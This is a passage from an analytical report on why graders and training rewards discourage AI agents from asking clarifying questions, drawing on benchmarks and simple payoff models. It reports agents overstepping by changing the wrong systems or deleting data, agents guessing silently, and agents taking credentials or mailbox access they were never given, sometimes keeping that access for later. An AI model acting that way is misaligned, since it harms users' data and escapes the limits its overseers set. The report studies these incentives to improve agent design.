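The method scores a direct answer the same way, by the share of users it satisfies without further conversation. If a question and an answer tie, the answer wins. In the football example with three users, naming Ronaldo straight away scores 2/3. Asking which sport they mean scores 1 if the model then answers everyone correctly. Asking about the time period still ends with Ronaldo for all three, so it scores 2/3 and loses the tie. The method therefore penalises useless questions without a rule for what makes a question good.

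The test used 1,960 queries from AmbigQA. Of these, 1,172 were ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 answers each. The score was F1, out of 100, which combines the share of a model's answers that were correct with the share of the wanted answers it found. For models that asked a clarifying question, an answer counted only if the model gave it to the user who wanted it.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
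|---|---|---|---|
| To answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| To ask, before DPO | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| To ask, with single-turn scores | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| To ask, with double-turn scores | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Double-turn scores beat single-turn scores by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that useful questions are hard to identify with single-turn annotation. But Starling ranked questions only against other questions, never against answers, so its rankings could not penalise asking. The result shows that single-turn scores are a poor basis for choosing which question to ask, but it does not show whether they discourage questions altogether.

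The methods also differed in ways other than the number of turns. The double-turn labels rewarded matching the accepted answers to the training queries, which is close to what the final test measured. Starling was a general reward model that had no access to those answers and had learned from AI feedback rather than from human annotators. Some of its disadvantage may come from these differences.

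The results for unambiguous queries raise another doubt. If double-turn training worked mainly by resolving ambiguity, its advantage should be greatest on ambiguous queries. In fact it was greater on the unambiguous ones:

| Advantage of double-turn over single-turn scores | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous queries | 7.3 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Ambiguous queries | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

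Zhang and colleagues observe that asking questions can help a model find the right answer even when a query has only one. They suspect that what is ambiguous to a language model often differs from what is ambiguous to people. Another explanation is that the simulated user's replies contain hints. The simulated user has the wanted answer before it replies, and although the researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, a reply can narrow the possibilities without stating it. A real user who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer and couldn't give such hints.

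### Choosing whether to ask

The models in the main comparison asked about every query, which would irritate anyone with a clear one. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained models that could either ask or answer. Here the double-turn labels did compare questions with direct answers, and DPO made all three models ask more often. The average number of turns gives the rates:

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
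|---|---|---|---|
| Queries met with a question, before DPO | 12% | 40% | 43% |
| Queries met with a question, after DPO | 56% | 57% | 61% |
| F1 before DPO | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| F1 after DPO | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

In this comparison, the rate of asking questions was higher after preference training than before, even though every tie went to the direct answer. Preference training therefore does not necessarily suppress questions.

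The models were much worse at recognising when to ask. Their choices matched human labels of which queries were ambiguous 53.7% to 54.3% of the time. Random choices with the same overall share of questions would have matched 51.1% to 52.1% of the time. Since about 60% of the test queries were ambiguous, a model that always asked would have matched more labels than any of the three did.

Agreement with human labels is a harsh standard, because a question is useless if the model cannot use the reply. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models answered directly when a query was unambiguous and the direct answer would have been right. The models beat random choice on this measure by about 4 to 6 points. A separate classifier trained to predict ambiguity agreed with the human labels 59% of the time for Llama 2, but the resulting answers were slightly worse, with an F1 of 23.9 against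 24.3.

When the three models chose when to ask, they asked clarifying questions on more than half of the queries but gained only a quarter to just over a third of the improvement that always asking with double-turn scores achieved over always answering. The quality of their questions, which the researchers say could be improved, may explain part of the shortfall.

Testing whether single-turn scores suppress questions would require running DPO on the same starting models with single-turn comparisons between questions and answers, a condition Zhang and colleagues did not include. They cite earlier evidence that single-turn RLHF encourages overconfident replies, and that a base model's probabilities match its accuracy fairly well before RLHF but less well afterward. Overconfidence could make a model ask fewer questions, but those findings concern confidence in an answer, and a model can be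 right about Ronaldo's salary while misjudging which sport the user had in mind.

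## What a pass/fail grader with no user rewards

A rater who compares two replies can recognize a good clarifying question, but many agents get their score from a program that checks only the finished work. If the environment also has no user, even a sensible question cannot raise the score. The agent does better by guessing, and often better still by looking for the missing detail itself.

### A coding task from start to finish

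SWE-bench gives agents real issues from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) describes how a run works in OpenHands, a harness for coding agents:

1. The harness gives the agent the text of the issue and some instructions on how to proceed.
2. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment that holds the project and the software it needs. It can read files, run commands and edit code.
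3. The run ends when the agent calls a "finish" action or reaches the maximum number of steps.
4. The harness collects the agent's changes to the files as a patch.
5. The harness applies the patch to a fresh copy of the project and runs the tests for that task.

*Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026), a paper on coding agents, lists four actions for OpenHands: run a command, write down a thought, view or edit a file, and finish. None of them lets the agent ask a user a question and wait for the reply.

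The tests come in two kinds, which *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains for a related benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and must pass after a correct fix. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and must continue to, which checks that the agent has not broken anything. An agent succeeds only if both kinds pass.

Suppose an issue doesn't say whether a function should return an empty list or raise an error when it finds no data. The tests may accept only one of these. If an agent noticed the gap and ended its run by asking which behaviour the user wants, the tests would fail just as they would if it had done nothing, because they check only the patch.

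A score of zero is often fair for an agent that stops to ask a question. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human annotators checked to make sure the descriptions were clear and the tasks could be solved from the information given. An agent that stops to ask on a task like that has usually missed something it could have worked out. Scoring questions zero causes problems when the task does leave out something the agent needs.

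### What happens to the question

The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a software framework for testing models. Its documentation describes a minimal agent loop in which the run ends when the model stops calling tools, and lists urging the model to continue as an optional addition. Without that addition, a model that writes a question instead of calling a tool ends its run with the work unfinished.

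According to UK AISI's *Agent Protocol*, Inspect's ready-made agent runs until the model calls a "submit" tool, and prompts the model to continue if it stops before then. The default message, given in UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, is to "proceed to the next step using your best judgement" and to submit if the task is complete. It is included because models sometimes fail to call a tool. A model that has just asked a question gets the same message, so it has used a turn without getting an answer and still has to guess or look for one.

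Under the same grader, an agent that asks a question therefore loses the whole reward in one harness but only uses up a single turn in the other. Training in the second kind of environment should discourage questions much less.

Inspect allows one attempt by default, but developers can let the agent try again if the scorer marks its answer wrong. An agent facing two possible readings of a task could then submit an answer for one and, if it fails, submit an answer for the other, so it would pass every time without asking a clarifying question.

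Developers can include a user in tasks that are graded automatically. UK AISI's *Standard Tools* includes tools that let a model ask the user questions or send notifications.

### Payoffs for asking, guessing and looking

A simple mathematical model shows how these rules rank the agent's choices. A pass is worth 1 and a failure 0. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's best guess about the missing detail is right, *q* the chance that looking finds the detail, and *c* the amount subtracted for looking. In this model, an agent with the right detail completes the task, and an agent whose search fails falls back on its best guess.

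| Action | Expected payoff | With *p* = 0.6, *q* = 0.5, *c* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and ask | 0 | 0 |
| Guess | *p* | 0.6 |
| Gather information | *q* + (1 − *q*)*p* − *c* | 0.8 |

Gathering beats guessing when *q* + (1 − *q*)*p* − *c* is greater than *p*, which simplifies to *c* < *q*(1 − *p*). Gathering helps only if it finds the detail and the guess would have been wrong, and *q*(1 − *p*) is the chance of both. In the example this is 0.2, so gathering is worthwhile as long as it reduces the expected reward by less than a fifth of the full reward. A pass/fail grader usually deducts nothing for gathering, so *c* comes from the step limit, if reading files leaves too few steps to finish the work.

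If only the user knows the detail, *q* is 0. Looking then adds nothing, so guessing is best if looking has any downside. The request to return one of several shirts is an example.

Adding more possible readings can help a clarifying question when people compare replies, but not when a pass/fail grader scores them with no user present. With five equally likely readings, the grader still gives a guess an average of 0.2 and the question 0.

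Guessing scores higher than asking only on tasks where guesses sometimes succeed. If *p* and *q* are both 0, guessing, looking and asking all score 0, so the scores don't distinguish between them.

### What real tasks suggest about *p* and *q*

Pu and colleagues give a rough picture of how *p* varies. They deleted one or two pieces of information from complete tasks and ran agents several times on each shortened version. They call a version "outcome-critical" if the agents always failed, "divergent" if results varied and some runs succeeded, and "benign" if the agents reliably filled the gap. These labels correspond roughly to a *p* near 0, in between, and near 1. However, the agents could also look for the missing information, so the labels reflect both guessing and searching.

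One source of tasks was TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm where agents do office work. Of the 233 shortened versions, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent and 15 were benign. The other 18 had become different but complete tasks. These shares don't describe ordinary requests, because the researchers prioritized removing details that seemed important and hard to guess. Some of the tasks were also too difficult for the agents even with full instructions, so the missing detail did not always cause repeated failures.

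In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 programming sessions from SWE-chat. In 56% of them, the opening instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. The researchers judged that 52% of the useful requirements users added later could have been inferred from the project, which is close to the example's *q* of 0.5.

However, an agent may fail to find a detail that is there. Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks in which every missing requirement was discoverable. In one task, a shop's checkout keeps timing out and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, with only the confirmation lost, so a simple retry charges customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, so asking them would not reveal it, and a score that favours looking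 over asking is right in this case.

On these tasks, eight leading models had first-submission success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with partial instructions than with complete ones. GPT-5.6-Sol, for instance, completed 64.1% of tasks with complete instructions and 10.9% with partial ones. When the researchers told it to treat the partial instructions as complete, which is close to making it guess, it completed 3.1%.

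These three figures give a rough value for *q*. Dividing the two lower rates by 64.1% adjusts for tasks the model could not do anyway, and gives about 0.17 for gathering and 0.05 for guessing. If looking carries no penalty, the payoff formula then gives a *q* of about 0.13. The same calculation gives 0.26 for Kimi-K3, the highest of the eight, and 0.02 for GLM-5.3-Flash, the lowest. The values are low partly because the agent had to meet all five of a task's requirements to pass, and the partial instructions left out at least three of them.

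Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed runs, including some by weaker models. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one it had made up. In another 21, the agent ran a check that displayed the violation but did nothing about it. So *q* must be the chance that the agent both finds the detail and uses it. At *q* = 0.13, gathering earns an expected reward of only 0.65, compared with 0.6 for guessing, so a penalty of just over 0.05 for gathering would make guessing the better choice.

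### Adding a user, or adding access

Suppose developers add a simulated user who answers 95% of the time, and subtract 0.05 from the score for the interruption. If the user doesn't answer, the agent guesses and is right 60% of the time. The expected score for asking is then 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6 − 0.05, or 0.93. Asking was the worst choice, but it now scores higher than ordinary information gathering, even though the final check is unchanged.

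Pu and colleagues gave agents the same shortened tasks with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user, and kept each benchmark's own measure of success. On 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% without the tool and 78% with it. The four other models gained between 21 and 32 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 79%.

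These percentages count a task as solved if at least one of three runs succeeded, which favors guessing. If the runs are independent, a guess with a 60% chance of being right has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs. Asking could therefore help more on a single run than these figures suggest.

Developers can also raise an agent's score by giving it more places to look, and an agent can sometimes do this for itself. It might open private messages in which the user mentioned the detail, or use a password it came across in a file. Suppose wider access raises *q* from 0.5 to 0.9:

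| Action | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Gather with ordinary tools | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Ask the simulated user | 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6 − 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Gather with wider access | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 | 0.96 |

The penalty for wider access would have to exceed 0.16 before ordinary gathering became the better choice. A grader that checks only the final result applies no such penalty. The tests pass whether the agent found the detail in the project's documentation or in a file it had no permission to open, as happened with a forbidden credential source in AM-Bench.

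With the simulated user present, a penalty of just over 0.03 on access is enough to make asking the best of the four options. Asking loses to unpenalized access only because the example deducts for the user's time. Without that deduction, asking would score 0.98. Pu and colleagues give good reasons for some penalty. Questions interrupt the user, hold up the work until the reply arrives, and can reduce the user's confidence in the agent if they come too often. But a developer who penalizes questions and not access makes access more attractive.

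An agent can also look first and ask only if it finds nothing. This scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.93 = 0.965 with ordinary tools and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.93 = 0.993 with wider access. Wider access still scores higher, but its advantage falls from 0.16 to 0.028.

In general, the advantage is the increase in *q* multiplied by 1 − *f*, where *f* is the value of what the agent does when its search fails. This value is 0.6 if the agent can only guess and 0.93 if it can ask someone who usually answers, so an agent that can ask gains much less from searching where it shouldn't.

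### One training update with eight runs

Rewards affect a model's habits only if training uses them. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), runs the model several times on the same task and compares each run's reward with the group's average. The difference is called the run's advantage. Training makes the actions in a run more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

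Suppose a model attempts an incomplete task eight times in an environment where a question ends the run:

| Action | Rewards | Average reward | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask and stop | 0, 0 | 0 | −0.625 |
| Guess | 1, 1, 0 | 0.667 | +0.04 |
| Gather | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | +0.375 |

Five of the eight runs pass, so the mean reward is 0.625. Each passing run has an advantage of 0.375, and each failing run has an advantage of −0.625. The usual version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is about 0.48 here. That roughly doubles every advantage but doesn't change their order or signs.

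The update treats a wrong guess and a good question identically. Overall, it slightly reinforces guessing because two of the three guesses were right.

That push exists only while questions lower the average. If the model stops asking and the other six runs turn out as before, the mean rises to 0.833. Guessing then averages −0.167 and gathering +0.167, so further training moves the model from guessing towards gathering. On a task where gathering cannot help, no available action scores better than guessing. If two runs ask and four of six guesses pass, the mean is 0.5, the questions get −0.5 and the guesses average +0.167. Training would keep favouring guesses until the model stopped asking.

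When every run in a group fails, each reward equals the group average, so the model gets no update. The model therefore learns nothing about asking from the tasks that most need a question, where guesses never work and searching doesn't turn up the missing information. The pressure against asking comes from tasks where a guess sometimes succeeds and from fully specified tasks, which need no question.

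The harness also affects the result. If it had replied "use your best judgement" in the two runs where the agent asked a question, the agent would have guessed or looked for the answer, and each run would probably have passed. Their average advantage would then have been close to that of the other runs.

Once a model rarely asks questions, it can be hard to train it to ask again. GRPO learns only from actions that the model tries, so a model that never asks gets no reward for asking, even after developers add a helpful user. Researchers have described a related problem, called information self-locking, in agents that learn only from final results.

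The eight runs rank three actions under one grader on one task, so they don't show how the habit generalises. A model trained this way might ask fewer questions everywhere, or it might learn that questions are useless in a container with a finish action and keep asking people who can reply. Finding out which happens requires testing the trained model in a different setting.

### Graders that give "I don't know" no credit

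*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to invented facts. It compares a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. The student should always answer. The researchers prove that this holds for any grader that returns 1 or 0 and gives 0 to every abstention, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right and therefore a higher expected score than "I don't know".

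They list requests for clarification among the responses that such graders give no credit. They also reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench, were graded this way. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) extends the point to training. When GRPO trains a model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, any reply that doesn't contain the matching number gets zero. The paper adds that for open-ended answers, unlike multiple choice, guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer. This is the same exception as when *p* is 0.

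*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) later measured how much the scoring rule matters, using four models' answers to 4,326 factual questions. The researchers also tried a safeguard in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard lowered accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61. When the researchers rescored the same responses and took away a point for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who chose between the two versions by accuracy would reject the more cautious one. The study did not train any models, so it shows which behaviour the score favours but not how far training on that score would change a model.

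Asking a clarifying question differs from saying "I don't know" in several ways. A model says "I don't know" because it lacks a fact, and a better model would have the fact. With an ambiguous request, a model can know everything about both readings and still have only a 60% chance of choosing the one the user meant. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover this kind of ambiguity. Their example is a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. The theory defines errors by the question and answer alone, and neither shows the mistake.

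"I don't know" is also a complete response, while a question is supposed to lead to another turn. The 2026 paper proposes giving an abstention a fixed credit, *t*, so that a model scores best by answering only when its chance of being right is above *t*. If questions counted as abstentions and *t* were 0.75, asking would score higher than a guess worth 0.6, but a pointless question would earn the same 0.75 as a useful one. With a simulated user to reply, the useful question in the earlier example scores 0.93, while a question whose answer settles nothing leaves the agent to guess and scores 0.55.

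A student taking an exam also can't look anything up. Kalai and colleagues (in the 2025 paper) do consider models that can search, and point out that the grader still rewards a guess when the search fails, which is the (1 − *q*)*p* part of the gathering formula. Their argument covers what the model should say at that point, but not how far an agent will go to make the search succeed. Credit for abstaining helps a little, because an agent that can stop and score 0.75 gains less from finding the missing detail. The advantage of wider access falls from 0.16 to 0.10, compared with 0.028 when the agent can ask a user.

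## How often agents guess when instructions are incomplete

When scoring gives no credit for asking a question, guessing is often an agent's best choice. Agents tested in 2025 and 2026 often guessed, but the rate varied widely. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, asked a question in 79% of runs on one set of incomplete tasks and in 11% on another. The rate also depends heavily on whether the researchers told the agent it could ask.

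### When nobody mentions questions

Wen and colleagues gave their deep research agents no hint that a query might be incomplete. They took research questions from three test sets and had a language model remove the scope, the precise terms, the user's preferences about the answer, or all three. The same language model then sorted the agents' replies by whether they asked the user something, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing a gap. Its labels closely matched human labels on a sample of 192 replies.

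With all three kinds of detail removed, the results varied across the test sets as follows:

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

GPT-5.4 was the only agent that asked clarifying questions with any regularity, and it did so in fewer than 10% of runs when only one kind of detail was missing. The paper gives no rates for complete queries, so agents may state some assumptions out of habit rather than because details are missing.

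When details were missing from the query, the agents' answers scored 26% to 65% lower against what the complete query had asked for. One query concerned an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The citations still supported the agents' claims about as well as before, so a reader who checked the sources would not discover that a report had answered a different question.

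Coding agents were just as unlikely to ask. *Ambig-SWE* used GPT-4o to rewrite the issues in SWE-bench Verified as short summaries without the code snippets and error messages. On average, the summaries kept less than 9% of the names and other specific entities in the originals. The six models still almost never asked questions unless the prompt told them to. The standard prompt may have contributed, because it listed five steps, from exploring the project to checking unusual cases, and none of them was to ask the user.

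Some guesses were right. In an issue about interpreting two-digit years in dates, Qwen 3 Coder recalled the relevant internet standards, decided that the program's cutoff year was the problem, and wrote a fix that worked. The researchers warn that correct assumptions like this may inflate the model's results, and that some models may have seen the public benchmark in training. Neither advantage would help much with a company's private conventions.

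Agents can also overlook a vague detail more easily than a missing one. Pu and colleagues compared the two on office tasks, using Gemini 3 Flash with no user to question. The model completed 29.6% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they deleted details, but only 19.2% when they replaced the details with vague phrases such as "the file". They found that vague phrases often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions.

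### When a guess changes the wrong thing

A poor guess in a research report wastes the reader's time, but on a live computer system it can delete someone's data. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this risk with UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 kinds of operations task. They include deleting old branches of a project, rolling back a release and silencing an alert. Each task comes in 32 wordings, for a total of 2,208 instructions, which differ in three respects:

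- **Intent:** how clearly the instruction states the action, on four levels.
- **Target:** how precisely it identifies the object to change, on four levels. The most precise gives a full name, and the vaguest uses a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- **Blast radius:** how far the harm from a mistake would spread, on two levels.

The environment and the correct action stay the same across all 32 wordings, so differences in an agent's behaviour can be traced to the instruction.

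A program compares the system before and after each run. A run is a safe success if the agent performed the intended action and nothing more. It oversteps if the agent changed the wrong object, exceeded the necessary scope, or both. Using a more destructive command than necessary counts as excessive scope even if the target is right. If the agent took no action, a language model judges from the agent's final message whether it asked a question, refused, or deferred, for instance by only writing a plan.

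The researchers tested five combinations of harness and model, with approval prompts switched off. The first five columns of figures are percentages of all runs:

| Harness and model | Safe success | Overstep | Ask | Refuse | Defer | Overstep, as % of runs that acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 | 2.2 | 10.4 | 58 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 25.7 | 56 |
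| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 56 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 56 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 0.2 | 18.6 | 68 |

The paper's abstract puts the share of runs that crossed at least one boundary at 55.8% to 67.8%. The results show that this range covers only the runs in which the agent acted. Out of all runs, 27.0% to 46.3% overstepped. (The paper's separate rates for runs that completed nothing cannot be right as printed, because together with the safe successes and oversteps they total 115% to 121%.)

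DeepSeek-V4 had the most safe successes and the most oversteps, because it acted in 83% of runs and rarely asked. A developer who counted only safe successes would choose it over the four combinations that were more cautious.

Vague targets caused the most problems. When the instruction gave the target's full name, the agents acted in 70.9% of runs, and 67.9% of those actions were safe successes. With the vaguest targets, they acted in 59.5% of runs, but 8.6% of those actions were safe successes. The share of all runs that ended in safe success therefore fell from about 48% to about 5%. DeepSeek-V4 has more weight in these pooled figures because it contributed more scored runs than the others.

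Vague instructions don't account for every overstep. Agents also overstepped in nearly a third of actions on fully named targets, although the instructions for some of those actions were unclear about what to do. Agents exceeded the necessary scope in 60% to 77% of runs on tasks that involved live traffic or shared infrastructure, and in no more than 38% of runs on other types of system.

Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest that a choice between several visible branches gives the agent a specific question to ask, while a vague intention does not. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%), although a wrong guess would do far more damage if it spread.

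The harness also mattered. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped without asking. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex makes asking an explicit option, but they did not test this by adding or removing a tool for asking questions. The difference fits the view in AM-Bench that asking depends on both the model and its harness.

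### When researchers invite questions

*Ambig-SWE* tested three invitations of increasing strength. The mildest told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest said that its success depended on having all the relevant details. The agent received either a summarised issue or the complete one. In each pair below, the first figure is how often it asked about summarised issues, and the second is how often it asked about complete ones:

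| Model | Mildest invitation | Strongest invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 34% / 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% / 30% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 94% / 93% |

Under the prompt that most strongly encouraged questions, only Claude Sonnet 4 asked often when details were missing and rarely when they were not. Llama asked about almost everything, so its 94% is weak evidence that it noticed the gaps. DeepSeek-V2 asked less when the prompt encouraged questions more, and Qwen never asked under any of the three prompts. All six models are from 2024 or 2025, and the researchers counted only questions in the first three turns.

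Pu and colleagues tested newer models and gave them a clearer hint. The system prompt said that the task might be missing critical information, told the agent to use an `ask_user` tool to get it, and warned that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. The share of runs with at least one question still varied widely:

| Model | Tool-use tasks (MCP-Atlas) | Office tasks (TheAgentCompany) | Programming tasks (SWE-Bench Pro) |
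|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

The ideal rate of asking is below 100%, because agents could reliably fill the gap themselves in 20% of the tool-use tasks and 35% of the programming tasks. GPT-5.2's 97% rate on the tool-use tasks therefore includes needless questions. The low rates are harder to justify, because agents consistently failed without the missing detail in 31% of the programming tasks when the benchmark was built, yet three of the four models asked in no more than 12% of runs.

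The researchers also varied how busy the user seemed. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 100 tool-use tasks three times each. It asked 186 questions with the standard prompt, 266 when an added note described the user as a supervisor waiting to answer, and 124 when the note described a busy executive who should be interrupted only to avoid a factual failure.

Asking the supervisor questions raised the average share of intermediate goals the model met by 25.6 percentage points, compared with 16.7 for asking the executive. The model thus gave up some success to interrupt less often. It asked most of its questions on tasks that needed them, averaging 0.99 per run when the detail was essential and the supervisor was waiting, and 0.22 when it could infer the detail and the executive was busy. A model's question rate under one prompt is therefore a poor guide to its rate under another.

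### How much an answer restores

To measure what answers are worth, *Ambig-SWE* told agents that the user was holding back useful details and instructed them to ask. A simulated user had the complete issue and replied that it did not have the information if a question went beyond it. This made the greatest difference for the stronger models:

| Model | Success with questions, as a share of success on complete issues |
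|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 | up to 80% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% |

The largest relative improvement over working without questions was 74%. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4 should be treated with some caution because different parts of the paper imply different success rates for it. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, and this information helped weaker models more than their own exploration did. DeepSeek-V2 solved 13% of issues when it asked for those locations and under 5% when it didn't.

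These agents knew that something was missing, so the results show what an agent gains once it decides to ask. In practice, agents also have to notice when information is missing, and real users may be less cooperative than the simulated one.

Pu and colleagues let the agent decide whether to ask. On tool-use tasks where the missing detail was essential, the `ask_user` tool raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 14% to 70%, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. On the equivalent programming tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 0% to 71%. On office tasks, many of which were difficult even with full instructions, the gains across all versions were only 4 to 7 points.

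Poor questions also limited the gains. According to a language-model judge, agents asked too little in 26% of the runs with questions and asked about the wrong part of the task in 41%. Among the runs with questions that failed, these figures were 48% and 58%. Unlike the agents, the judge had information about which details were missing.

Agents can do better when a test focuses on clarification. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) removed goals and requirements from 750 short programming problems or made their terms ambiguous, then scored what agents asked about rather than how often they chose to ask. GPT-5-Coder identified 66% of the missing requirements in its first reply and had recovered 95% by the end of a scripted conversation. This suggests that some models are much more reliable at forming useful questions than at deciding to ask them, although short problems have fewer details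 to miss than a large project does.

### Silent guesses and stated assumptions

When an agent states an assumption instead of guessing silently, the user has a chance to correct it. UnderSpecBench, *Ambig-SWE* and the study by Pu and colleagues record whether the agent asked and what it changed, but not whether it stated its assumptions. An agent that deletes the wrong branch therefore gets the same result whether or not it announced its choice.

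Wen and colleagues compared answers that stated an assumption with answers that showed no awareness that details were missing. They tested four conditions, which differed in the details removed. In three of them, the answers that stated an assumption lost more quality. In one case, the researchers replaced the name of a species with "a fungus" in a question about how temperature affects the nets it uses to trap prey. DR Tulu's answer stated that it would cover two related systems, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

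Stating the assumption did not necessarily make the answers worse. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice the most serious gaps and miss the mild ones, in which case the queries where they noticed a gap would have produced worse answers anyway. The score also covers only the first report, so it misses the benefit of a stated assumption, which comes when the user reads it and replies.

Stating an assumption and proceeding can be the best choice, as in a small task from Pu and colleagues. The agent has to create a formatted copy of a spreadsheet and change the background colour of the header cells. The original instruction specified sky blue, but the shortened one gives no colour. The unformatted sheet stays as it was, so a wrong colour is easy to fix.

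Suppose the agent chooses light blue, and 70% of users would be happy with it. Answering a question takes the user two minutes, including the interruption. Reading a one-line note about the colour takes 0.1 minutes. If the colour is wrong, asking for another and checking the result takes three more minutes. A user who gets no note discovers a wrong colour only after sending the file to colleagues, and then needs ten minutes to fix it.

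| Choice | Calculation | Average minutes of the user's time |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 2 | 2.0 |
| Choose light blue and say so | 0.1 + 0.3 × 3 | 1.0 |
| Choose light blue silently | 0.3 × 10 | 3.0 |

Stating the assumption takes half as much of the user's time as asking and a third as much as guessing silently. The agent does the same work whether it states the assumption or guesses silently, so the difference between those two comes entirely from one line in its closing message. A grader that checks only for sky blue would fail both.

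Guessing is better than asking as long as a correction takes less than about six minutes, since (2 − 0.1) / 0.3 is 6.3. Correcting a deep research report can easily take longer, because the user may have to read several pages before realising that the assumption was wrong, and then wait for another search. Participants who used DR Tulu in Wen and colleagues' study could not send a follow-up message and had to submit a new query each time.

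A deleted database or branch may be impossible to restore, so the agent would have to state its assumption before deleting anything and wait for the user's reply, which amounts to asking a question.

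## Looking for the answer alone, and when that becomes acquiring access

When an agent looks for a missing detail itself, this is usually harmless and often what the user would prefer. The important choice comes when the permitted sources run out, and the agent can either ask the user or turn to sources nobody gave it.

### Four steps in one office task

Suppose a manager asks an office agent to summarise last quarter's sales for a meeting, and doesn't say whether to count goods that customers returned. The agent could take up to four steps:

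| Step | In the sales task | Acquiring access? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the files supplied | The agent opens the attached spreadsheet and its notes | No |
| Search permitted sources | It looks through the shared drive for a sales policy or an earlier summary | No |
| Use a restricted source or credential | It finds the finance director's password in a script and opens her mailbox to see how she treats returns | Yes |
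| Keep access for later tasks | It saves the password so that it can open the mailbox again next quarter | Yes |

Only the fourth step is a general-purpose means, something that helps with many different goals. In the first three, the agent seeks one fact for one task, even if it breaks a rule to get it. A saved password would also help with future requests.

A rule separates the second step from the third, but the action may look the same, since opening the shared drive and opening the mailbox could take the same command. An agent can therefore acquire access without any interest in access, because it doesn't know the rule or doesn't check.

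Some cases fall between these two steps. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have permission to use several tools and pick a more powerful one than the task needs. To answer a question about the user's calendar, for example, an agent could use a tool that reads only the calendar, or one that also reaches the user's emails and files. The agent is authorised to use the second tool, but doing so gives it more access than it needs, so a mistake or an attack could do more damage.

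### Searching in place of asking

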